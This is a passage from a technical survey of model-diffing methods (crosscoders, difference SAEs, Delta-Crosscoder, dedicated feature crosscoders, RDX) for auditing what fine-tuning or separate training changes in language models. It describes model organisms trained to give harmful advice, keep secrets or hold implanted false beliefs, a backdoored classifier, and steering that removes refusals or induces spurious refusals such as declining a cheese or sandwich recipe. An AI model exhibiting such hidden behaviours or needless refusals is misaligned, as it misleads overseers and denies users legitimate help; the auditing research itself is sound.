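One reason may be that the budget favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model. The crosscoder favours the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent is more important to the chat model. When the researchers gave each model its own budget to remove this bias, the crosscoder found more chat-only latents, but more of them showed decoupling, and the number of chat-specific ones did not rise.

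The same bias affects crosscoders with an L1 penalty. In the follow-up that Shi and colleagues describe, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated concepts. An exclusive latent helps to reconstruct only one model, so the training objective favours it only if it is useful more often. The same gap appeared in a toy model with 700 known factors and 1,024 latents but vanished with 450 factors and 4,096 latents, so a larger dictionary may help. The bias towards frequently active latents is a problem for auditors because ordinary testing is most likely to miss rare behaviours.

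### What the chat-only latents respond to

Many of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma have a fairly clear meaning. One responds to requests for dangerous instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another responds to a remark about disliking French people, but neither responds to the other's input. A third is active when the user asks for the current price of gold, which the model cannot look up, but not when the user asks what determines the price. Other latents respond to false statements by the user, jokes, questions about the model's own feelings, and the length of answer the user wants.

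Minder and colleagues tested the first two latents by steering the chat model while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" Adding the first latent's direction made the model reply that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home because the process requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. Adding the second, at five times the strength, made it warn about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model then answered the question. The different responses suggest that the chat model has several kinds of refusal, which a single refusal direction would not distinguish.

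They also had a language model describe each latent, then use the description to distinguish text that activated the latent from similar text that did not. The descriptions of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents worked much worse for those with the most shrinkage and decoupling, but descriptions of the corresponding BatchTopK latents worked about equally well at all levels of both. A chat-only latent from an L1 crosscoder that seems meaningless may therefore be a side effect of the training loss.

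### Testing whether the latents matter

A latent can have a clear meaning without affecting what the model does. Minder and colleagues therefore tested how far the latents could turn base activations into chat activations. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the chat directions of a set S of latents,

h_S = h_base + Σ f·d_chat (summing over the latents in S)

and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token predictions and those of the real chat model, on 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The baseline is the same hybrid with nothing added.

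To test all the latents together, they replaced the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation, and kept the base model's reconstruction error. Excluding the first token of each answer, this reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they contain about the same information about the change.

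The two crosscoders differ in whether the relative decoder norm can find that information. The team took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm in each crosscoder and split them into a top and a bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead almost closed the gap with BatchTopK, which shows that the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents but that ranking by norm didn't identify them.

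The divergence in the baseline was more than three times as high over the first few tokens as over the whole answer, probably because the opening words determine whether the model will answer, refuse or ask a question. After that, the text gives the base model most of what it needs to continue in the same way.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. When the team copied the chat model's activations only at these tokens and kept the base activations elsewhere, the hybrid did as well as the one made with the top half of the latents, or slightly better. Experiments with KV-cache patching and transcoder adapters also traced fine-tuned behaviors partly to formatting tokens. Because three different methods gave similar results, the finding is less likely to be an artifact of crosscoders.

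Adding the chat model's reconstruction error to the base reconstruction reduced the divergence over full answers slightly more than using all the latents did. So the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to explain contains at least as much of the change in behaviour as the part it explained. Over the first nine tokens, adding the error reduced the divergence far less than using the latents. The two reductions for full answers add up to more than 100%, so they can't be read as shares of the difference. The percentages also exclude anything that fine-tuning changed in the upper half of the network, because every hybrid, including the baseline, already uses the chat model's upper layers.

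Minder and colleagues also mention that the crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses in new places. For example, the base model might represent an apology when one appears in a story, while the chat model activates the same direction whenever it is about to refuse. A latent for refusals would then have no base direction, because the base model doesn't represent an apology at that point. The latent would look like a new concept, even though fine-tuning only changed when the model uses an existing one.

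There may also be changes among the shared latents, which the team mostly did not explore. The relative decoder norm compares only the lengths of a latent's base and chat decoder vectors, not their directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of shared latents had base and chat directions with a cosine above 0.9. The other 39% count as shared even though the two models represent them noticeably differently.

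### Dictionaries for the chat model or the difference

Latent scaling may not need a crosscoder, because it works on any list of strengths and directions. Members of the same team later trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to pick out the latents that the base model lacked. They found many more chat-specific latents than with the crosscoder, and these latents did not activate unusually often. But this approach requires a dictionary for everything the chat model represents, just to find the small part that changed. It is also likely to miss old features that the chat model uses in new places, since one latent would cover both the old and new uses.

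As another alternative, the team trained an SAE directly on the difference h_chat − h_base. Anything both models represent identically cancels out before training, so the whole dictionary can represent what changed. In the hybrid test, the SAE's reconstruction reduced the divergence over full answers by 88%, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, while its error reduced it by only 30%. A much smaller version, with 2,304 latents, still reached 82%. Using only its latents with a ratio below 0.3 gave a 37% reduction, compared with 10–20% for the crosscoder's latents with a ratio below 0.3 or 0.6.

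A large latent in an SAE trained on activation differences isn't necessarily a new feature. The chat version of Gemma has larger activations than the base version, so a concept that both models share can leave a remainder after subtraction. If the concept's vector has length 1 in the base model and 1.2 in the chat model, the difference is a vector of length 0.2 in the same direction, and the SAE may learn a latent for it. Latent scaling gives a base-to-chat ratio of 1/1.2, or about 0.83, which correctly indicates that the concept is shared.

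Another short project trained a difference SAE on the same two Gemma models and looked for the latents behind particular changes in wording. The researchers chose tokens where the two models' predictions differed sharply, then used gradients to estimate which latent's direction would bring the base model's prediction closest to the chat model's. One latent seemed to discourage the word "concerns". After "I'm here to help with any questions", a hybrid model with the base model's lower layers and the chat model's upper layers continued with "or concerns" in 42% of samples. Adding the latent's direction reduced this to 2%.

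This latent keeps the model from writing a phrase, so someone who looked only for what its activating texts have in common could easily miss what it does. The researchers therefore also list the words that become more and less likely at the tokens where a latent matters most. They describe their findings as preliminary, and both sets of results on difference SAEs come from a single pair of small models.

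### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning, where the new data covers a single topic or behaviour, worsens the bias toward shared latents. Suppose the activations have length 100 and fine-tuning moves them by 1. Missing the change entirely adds only 1 to the squared error, compared with the activations' squared length of 10,000. A crosscoder with limited capacity can reduce its error more by better reconstructing what both models share.

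*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) makes three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder to deal with this. One adds a loss term for the error in predicting the difference between the two models' activations. In the example, a crosscoder that missed the change would predict none of that difference.

They also divide the dictionary in advance. One fifth of the latents are for shared features and have a larger budget of active latents, and the rest have a smaller budget. Only the second group can contribute to the new loss term:

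L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ f·(d_ft − d_base)‖²

where h_ft and d_ft belong to the fine-tuned model and the sum leaves out the shared latents. Dedicated feature crosscoders, which compare networks with separate training, also divide the dictionary in advance.

The third change is in the training text. Kassem and colleagues take 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and run both models on all the results. Ordinary web text may never involve the new behaviour, but the fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to. These answers make up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The team also includes the fine-tuning data when available. Outside auditors often don't have it, but the team reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

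They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each one, they ranked the non-shared latents by the length of one model's direction divided by the sum of both models' lengths. For each of the top three latents, they read the text that activated it most strongly and steered both models along its direction.

| Fine-tuning | Organisms | Effect of steering with the best latents |
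|---|---|---|
| Documents with false claims about a Kansas abortion vote or about baking cakes | 2 | The model raises the topic unprompted, and the base model accepts the false claim |
| A game in which the model hints at the word "gold" but must not say it | 1 | One latent produces riddles and another caution, but neither makes the model say the word |
| Harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, each in a Llama and a Qwen model | 6 | One latent controls how often the model gives harmful answers, and another how often it refuses |
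| Number sequences that pass on a preference for cats | 1 | Weak and inconsistent, but clearer when the prompt asks about a favourite animal |

In the baking case, the false claim was that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model correctly disagreed when asked, but agreed when the researchers added the latent's direction. In the word game, the text that most strongly activated one latent contained the word "gold", often in riddles about wedding rings or precious metals. Reading these examples revealed the secret, which steering alone would not have done.

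Kassem and colleagues count a method as successful on an organism if it finds at least one latent that passes these checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents but without the other changes succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the budget and on which of the paper's two counts is used. The paper calls the failures false positives, but they are false negatives, because the weaker methods failed to find a latent that was there.

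A person who already knows what an organism was trained to do may too readily judge that a latent matches it. A second test partly addresses this by asking a language model to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from only five of the texts that activated a latent most strongly and two steered answers. The language model's scores were comparable to the best published ones for a method based on the average activation difference, except on the preference for cats, where the simpler method did better. That method also lets an agent question the fine-tuned model, which may explain its advantage there.

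A method designed to magnify small differences might also find differences that don't exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had nearly equal directions in the two copies, with ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the other checks. This test is easy because identical models have identical activations, so the difference is exactly zero and the new loss term pushes each latent's two directions together. A harder test would use a model with some harmless fine-tuning, which changes every activation slightly but changes nothing of interest.

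Adding the latent for harmful advice to the base models made them give harmful advice too, and this worked better than subtracting the latent from the fine-tuned models to stop them from giving it. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the capability and that fine-tuning activated it. If so, a latent that belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model, judged by the lengths of its directions, can still describe something the base model can already do.

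## Comparing networks that were trained separately

Nearly all the methods for ordinary transformers described so far depend on the two models sharing a starting point, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do. Two models from different developers don't share one, so the hundredth number in one model's residual stream doesn't correspond to the hundredth number in the other's. The streams may also differ in width. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B uses 2,880 numbers per token, while DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B uses 4,096. The models may also split text into tokens differently, so the tenth token can be a different word in each. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's, or copying activations between them, is then impossible or meaningless.

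Researchers first have to learn an alignment, which is a mapping between the two models' activations, by running both models on the same text. Where the alignment is poor, the models may seem to differ even if they don't. For example, an alignment learned from text that never mentions whales may not match the two models' directions for whales, so it could look as if only one model represents them.

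### The dedicated feature crosscoder

A crosscoder can learn such an alignment because a latent's two directions can have different numbers of entries. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use one on models with different architectures.

The first step is to pair up the two models' tokens. An algorithm reads both token sequences from left to right and compares the text of the current tokens. If the text differs, it extends the shorter side until the two match. For example, if one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the algorithm pairs the activation at "1989" with the activation at "9". Attention only uses the current and earlier tokens, so "9" is the first position where the second model has processed the whole number. For Llama and Qwen, the algorithm paired tokens through to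 the end in 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts. Most of the failures were chats, often with unusual symbols or quotation marks.

The standard crosscoder is also biased towards shared latents. Anthropic compares it to a bilingual dictionary that has to give a translation for every word. Such a dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor looking for words unique to French would miss it. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, even the 500 latents most skewed towards Llama had Qwen directions about an eighth as long as their Llama directions.

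Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 latents belong only to model A, 5% only to model B, and the remaining 90% to both. The reconstructions are

ĥ_A = Σ f·d_A (over A's exclusive latents and the shared ones)

ĥ_B = Σ f·d_B (over B's exclusive latents and the shared ones)

and training minimises the sum of their squared errors, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped activating. A's exclusive latents get their strengths from A's activations alone and have no direction in B. They can't reduce B's error, so training never pushes them to represent something that B has too.

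This does not guarantee that A's exclusive latents represent concepts unique to A. A concept that both models have can still occupy one latent in each exclusive partition, as in the decoupling problem with standard crosscoders. The researchers also choose the partition sizes in advance, so the number of exclusive latents does not measure how much two models differ. A DFC trained on two identical models would still reserve about 6,550 latents for each.

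### A test with known concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial activations. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and made 2.5% of them (about 51) exclusive to each model. Each activation in model A was a sum of a few concepts with random strengths. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to the concepts' directions in model B. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activations and repeated the test with five random seeds. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

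The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents did. Its advantage was largest when there were fewer latents than concepts, which is probably true of real language models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because later checks can remove false positives but can't recover differences that the method missed. Its value depends on how well those checks work, and real models come with no list of true concepts to check against. The artificial models may have been easier to align than real ones, since they were designed so that an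 affine map existed between their shared concepts.

### Checking the alignment of Llama and Qwen

The main experiment compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chat. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance in these activations, so dividing the dictionary did not make the reconstruction worse.

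To check the alignment, they took three steering vectors that make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. Another method had produced these vectors without a crosscoder. For each vector v, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama directions had the highest cosine with v, and took a weighted average of the same latents' Qwen directions:

v_Qwen = Σ cos(d_Llama, v)·d_Qwen / Σ cos(d_Llama, v)

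They then used the rescaled vectors to steer Qwen, and its behaviour changed in much the same way as Llama's. With the vector for inventing facts, for example, both models made up Nobel Prize winners. No latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so successful steering depended on combining several latents.

This suggests that the shared latents align the two models well enough to transfer broad traits, although the evidence is example answers rather than scores. This evidence does not test the exclusive latents, since the shared latents could be well aligned and still leave out many concepts that both models have.

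### The exclusivity score

To test the exclusive latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a way to translate between the models without the crosscoder. They used model stitching, which learns an affine map from one model's activations to the other's by minimising mean squared error. The map turns a latent's direction d in Llama into a direction Wd + b in Qwen.

They then steered Llama with the original direction and Qwen with the translated one, at strengths from 1 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" A Claude model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, ignoring any loss of coherence. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer and 1 means it transferred almost perfectly.

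The researchers sampled 500 latents of each type and kept those with a clear meaning and a clear effect when steered. Scores for the DFC's exclusive latents were concentrated at 5. The standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents had fewer scores of 5 and many more of 1. The two crosscoders had nearly the same distribution of scores for shared latents, which suggests that the difference comes from how they handle exclusive latents.

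A low score is good evidence that a latent is not exclusive, because a successful transfer shows that the other model has a direction with the same effect. A high score is much weaker evidence that a latent is exclusive, because some latents with a score of 5 involve concepts that both models very probably have. One made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Others respond to hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and to leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen.

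The transfer may fail because the map is poor. Training the map minimises its average error, and a rare topic like floating islands contributes almost nothing to that average, so training does little to make the map translate it correctly. The other model may also represent the concept in a way that no linear map can capture, for example by spreading it over several directions that it combines nonlinearly.

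The paper's formula for translating a direction d also wrongly includes the constant b. Adding d to an activation x changes the translated activation from Wx + b to Wx + Wd + b, a difference of Wd, so the translated direction should be Wd alone. If the code includes b too, every translation contains the same irrelevant vector, which would make latents seem more exclusive. In three of the paper's five examples, strong steering made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", although the latents had little in common. The constant could be the cause, but so could excessive steering.

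The judge is another source of error. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of its ratings by hand, but they acknowledge that it may miss subtle similarities and that other prompts might give different scores. They also limit their claim to representations. An exclusive latent has no direct linear equivalent in the other model, but that model may still have learned the concept.

### National viewpoints in the two models

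The exclusive partitions contained more than 9,000 active latents with usable descriptions, too many to examine by hand. A Claude model flagged 602 of them as possibly relevant to safety or ideology. Most concerned general topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had a close counterpart in the other model's exclusive partition. For example, both partitions had latents for hacking techniques. Llama and Qwen refuse requests on such topics in similar ways, so these latents are probably false positives, though the models may instead produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

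The latents for national viewpoints had no such counterparts. One Qwen latent was active on text about human rights and political dissent in China. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party, because of how steering it changes Qwen's answers. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Subtracting the latent's direction made Qwen describe the protests and the military response, and adding it made Qwen defend the government. Other Qwen latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. Adding these made Qwen bring up the Chinese government's position in reply to "What's on your mind?"

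Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. Adding it turned balanced answers about the United States into claims of American superiority, but subtracting it had no clear effect. All of these latents had an exclusivity score of 5.

The evidence for a difference in ordinary behaviour is stronger for Qwen. Without steering, Qwen refused the question about Tiananmen Square and gave the government's position on Hong Kong. When unsteered Llama had to name the nation that was the pinnacle of human achievement, it suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. The American latent can produce a viewpoint, but this does not show that Llama normally expresses that viewpoint more than Qwen does.

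Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the DFC five times, with exclusive partitions of 5% in three runs, 3% in one and 1% in one. The table shows how often each latent appeared.

| Latent | DFC runs that found it | Found by the standard crosscoder (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 | No |
| Chinese loans | 3 of 5 | No |
| Hong Kong | 2 of 5 | No |
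| Taiwan | 2 of 5 | No |

The first row is less consistent than it looks. In one of the runs with 5% partitions, the latent that best fit the label "CCP alignment" covered authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. The closest match in the run with 3% partitions covered North Korea as well as China. The standard crosscoder's matching latent was similarly broad and ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so someone who read only the top thousand latents would have missed it. The DFC's main advantage here was that it found more specific latents, but which ones it found depended partly on chance.

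Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find censorship in Qwen because of earlier research. They then compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and found a difference they had not expected. A latent exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. Adding the latent made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it made the model attempt song lyrics, though it mostly invented them. They also found a CCP alignment latent in the DeepSeek model, but this does not independently replicate the Qwen result, because the DeepSeek model is a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B.

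The DFC does not replace the methods designed to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary tests on such a pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", a known problem in which the two exclusive partitions learn matching latents.

### Comparing neighbours instead of directions

Another approach compares which inputs each network represents as similar, which avoids the need to translate directions between networks. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) does this for vision models. Its method, RDX, starts from the similarities between pairs of inputs, as CKA does. Instead of computing one score, it looks for groups of images that one network represents as similar and the other does not.

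Both networks process the same images. For each image i, RDX ranks all the others by their distance from it, separately in each network, so neither the width nor the scale of the activations matters. If A_ij and B_ij are the ranks of image j in the two networks, the difference is

G_ij = tanh(γ · (A_ij − B_ij) / min(A_ij, B_ij))

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ is usually 0.05 or 0.1. The division gives more weight to close neighbours. With γ = 0.1, a pair that ranks 500th in A and 600th in B gets −0.02, while a pair that ranks 1st in A and 101st in B gets almost exactly −1. The first pair is distant in both networks, but the second is a close match in A only.

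RDX then gives each pair a connection strength of exp(−5G), about 1.1 for the first pair and 148 for the second, and averages the strengths for the two directions of each pair. A clustering algorithm finds groups with strong connections. From each group, RDX shows the user nine images that A treats as alike and B does not. Swapping the networks gives groups of images that only B treats as alike.

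Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on pairs of models with known differences. In one test, they trained one network on handwritten digits with every 5 relabelled as a 3, and another with every 9 relabelled as a 4. RDX showed that the first network mixed 3s with 5s and the second mixed 4s with 9s. In another test, they trained two networks on both normal and upside-down digits, but only one had separate labels for the upside-down ones. RDX showed that the other network mixed the two orientations. Across three such comparisons, two standard methods that analysed each network separately produced at most two relevant image grids out of six.

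A harder test used two saved copies of one network, with accuracies of 94% and 98% on the digits 3, 5 and 8. RDX found unusual digits that the weaker copy confused. A sparse autoencoder gave the misleading impression that the weaker copy separated the digits better.

They also represented photographs of birds by scores for 112 concepts chosen by people, then deleted the score for spotted wings. The RDX groups from the reduced scores mixed birds with and without spots, while the groups from the complete scores contained mostly spotted birds. The alternative method produced almost identical grids for both sets of scores, and none of the grids concerned spots.

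These results are more convincing than the paper's numerical score, which counts how many image pairs in the grids are closer in one network than in the other. RDX selects images for almost exactly this property, so it was likely to beat methods that don't on this score. The tests were also narrow, since the digit networks all had the same architecture and random seed, and the bird comparison changed only one entry in a list.

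A linear map can also remove differences between neighbours, so Kondapaneni and colleagues offer an optional step that first transforms one network's activations to maximise CKA with the other's. When they compared CLIP, a general image model, with a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs, one group of autumn maple leaves appeared only without this step. Both models could represent the group, but it was less prominent in the fine-tuned one. Even here, some alignment is needed to tell whether two networks represent different things or arrange the same things differently.

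A difference in content need not affect performance either. Kondapaneni and colleagues used RDX on photographs of primates and found that an image model called DINO often grouped them by surroundings, such as fences or grass, while its successor DINOv2 grouped them more by species. Yet simple classifiers trained on the two models' activations were 91.8% and 92.1% accurate. They acknowledge that linking the groups to performance needs more work. They have tested RDX only on images, and only in sets of up to about 5,000 because its memory use grows with the square of the number of images.

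## Why locating a difference does not explain it

Each method so far finds where the networks differ: in an output, a layer, a set of weights or a list of latents. For the backdoored digit classifier, the difference was in the score for 9. Someone who knows only this can't say which images now get a different answer. An explanation has to describe the change in terms a person understands and predict behaviour on new inputs. "The new network answers 9 whenever there is a small black diamond in the upper-right corner" does both. An explanation also has to describe how the changed part produces the behaviour, in this case by identifying which pixels the weights respond to and how that response raises the score for 9.

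Explaining the mechanism matters because different descriptions of a network's behavior can fit the same data. "Answers 9 to a black diamond" and "answers 9 to any dark patch in that corner" fit every poisoned training image equally well, but they predict different outputs for a black square. Someone could test a square if they thought of it, but knowing which pattern the weights match would show how the network responds to every shape.

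Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, similarly define a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm simpler than the network, together with a mapping from each step of the algorithm to the part of the network that carries it out. Under this definition, a location without an algorithm is an incomplete explanation.

Shi and colleagues divide claims about a feature into six levels, according to the evidence each level requires. The table applies these levels to a hypothetical feature for "the user wants praise".

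| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The activations carry the information | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations |
| 2 | The information is accessible | A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, reaches a stated accuracy |
| 3 | The direction is the right one | A method recovers the feature's own direction from the activations |
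| 4 | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5 | The model uses the feature | Adding or deleting it changes the amount of praise, through the pathway named in the claim |
| 6 | The account matches the mechanism | It predicts the effects of changes that played no part in building it |

A result can reach level 4 without reaching level 6, because a reconstruction can preserve behaviour while computing it differently. The patching and steering experiments described earlier reach level 5 at best.

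### One measure on two training runs

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also used tensor similarity to follow training on two other tasks, but they could say what the changes were for only one.

That task was modular addition, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a single bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these almost at once. Later, its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from chance to 100%, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. Accuracy then stayed at 100%, but tensor similarity showed that the function kept changing until near the end of training.

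The team could interpret this because researchers already knew how a small network can solve the task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had worked out the algorithm in a one-layer ReLU transformer. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is a frequency. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, which needs only products of sines and cosines:

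cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network's score for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies, and every term is largest when c is correct. Nanda and colleagues' main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the number one above it about −2. With k = 1 alone, the scores would be 1 and 0.998, so using several frequencies makes the correct answer easier to distinguish.

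The algorithm also helps explain the similarity scores. If two bilinear networks compute exactly this sum but have no frequency in common, their tensor similarity is 0, even though both always give the right answer. This is because the product of two cosines with different frequencies sums to zero over all a, b and c. If each network uses five equally strong frequencies and they share four, the similarity is 0.8. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues computed the frequencies from the weights of each saved copy and found that the frequencies also stabilised only near the end of training. The late changes were therefore probably a switch between different ways of getting the same answers.

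The Fourier account meets the criteria for an explanation unusually well. It predicts that Nanda and colleagues' transformer needs only its five frequencies. Deleting any one of them from the scores greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP activations that matter under the account halved the loss. Removing those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random. Nanda and colleagues also used the account to track progress that accuracy had hidden, and found that the network built most of the algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes over the data, before the accuracy on new pairs jumped.

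However, this explanation comes from work on other networks, not the bilinear layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show the layer's frequencies but no deletion experiments of this kind. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treats how networks use the frequencies in detail as a research question. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some operations in modular arithmetic have no known algorithm to look for.

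For the other task, ordinary language modelling, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. They saved 101 copies of the model during training, at shorter intervals early on. Tensor similarity divided these copies into blocks with sharp boundaries, whereas the existing measures separated only the earliest copies from the rest. The model's predictions of common short token sequences also kept changing through most of training, so something in the model probably changed at the boundaries. A senior author on the paper says they did not explore what it was.

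Tensor similarity is supposed to approximate the similarity of outputs on Gaussian inputs, which was one of the other measures. If that measure also blurred the later boundaries, some of them may be artifacts of shortcuts in the recursion for deep networks.

A boundary on its own shows only when the network changed, while an explanation would also describe what changed. Suppose someone guesses that one boundary marks the appearance of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, which researchers first studied in two-layer attention-only models. If the guess is right, copies saved after the boundary should be able to continue a repeated string of random tokens, and copies saved before it should not. Anyone with the saved copies could check this in a few minutes.

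### Why the gap is hard to close

The addition network had a natural set of coordinates, its frequencies. If training replaces one frequency with another, the weights for all 113 numbers change, so a list of changed weights would include most of the layer. A list of changed frequencies would have only two entries, the one removed and the one added. For networks that process text, nobody knows which coordinates would make a change this simple. The function alone doesn't determine them, since even x₁² + x₂² can be split into parts in more than one equally valid way.

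A change can also be in a part of the network that has several functions. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a network stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 1 input in 10,000. If fine-tuning then changes the weights that read h, locating the change there is correct but doesn't show which feature the model now treats differently. Because a linear probe can account for only half the variance of either feature, an auditor who used one might even conclude that neither feature is there.

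This kind of sharing also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that exist because features share space and that may have no purpose of their own. They consider these connections a central obstacle to moving from explaining one answer to explaining the whole model. The addition network was easier in this respect too, because 433 of its 512 neurons each responded almost entirely to a single frequency.

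Sparse dictionaries are meant to separate features that share dimensions, but a dictionary that replaces part of a network may compute the right outputs by a different method from the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained to imitate this layer normally learns the same method. When Olah made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this example and produced the whole answer at once. The sparsity penalty favours this because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

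The original layer has no such feature, and the two mechanisms give different outputs on some inputs. Suppose the memorised feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs, while the other features stay off. On the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. On (1, 0.9, 1) it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the original layer gives (1, 0.9, 1). A person reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer combines its inputs.

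Olah removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He calls these results preliminary and has low confidence in them. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, because shared neurons blur these responses.

Replacements that span several layers can depart further from the original network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy network whose true circuit was known, that such a replacement can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations with the same outputs. Training a network to be simple might not avoid the problem. A replication described in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suggests that circuits extracted from transformers with mostly zero weights may not match what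 those models compute.

Even an exact match between an explanation and the network may not settle the matter. Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions, so that they could check every possible explanation of a certain kind. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They searched in two ways:

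- **Location first.** They looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, then tried to interpret the neurons as logic gates. Many parts passed, and a single part could have several valid interpretations.
- **Algorithm first.** They proposed an algorithm and looked for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both of the algorithms they tried passed perfectly, each in several places.

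One neuron can have two interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes OR if any positive activation counts as true, and AND if only an activation of 2 does. Both interpretations are correct for all four input combinations.

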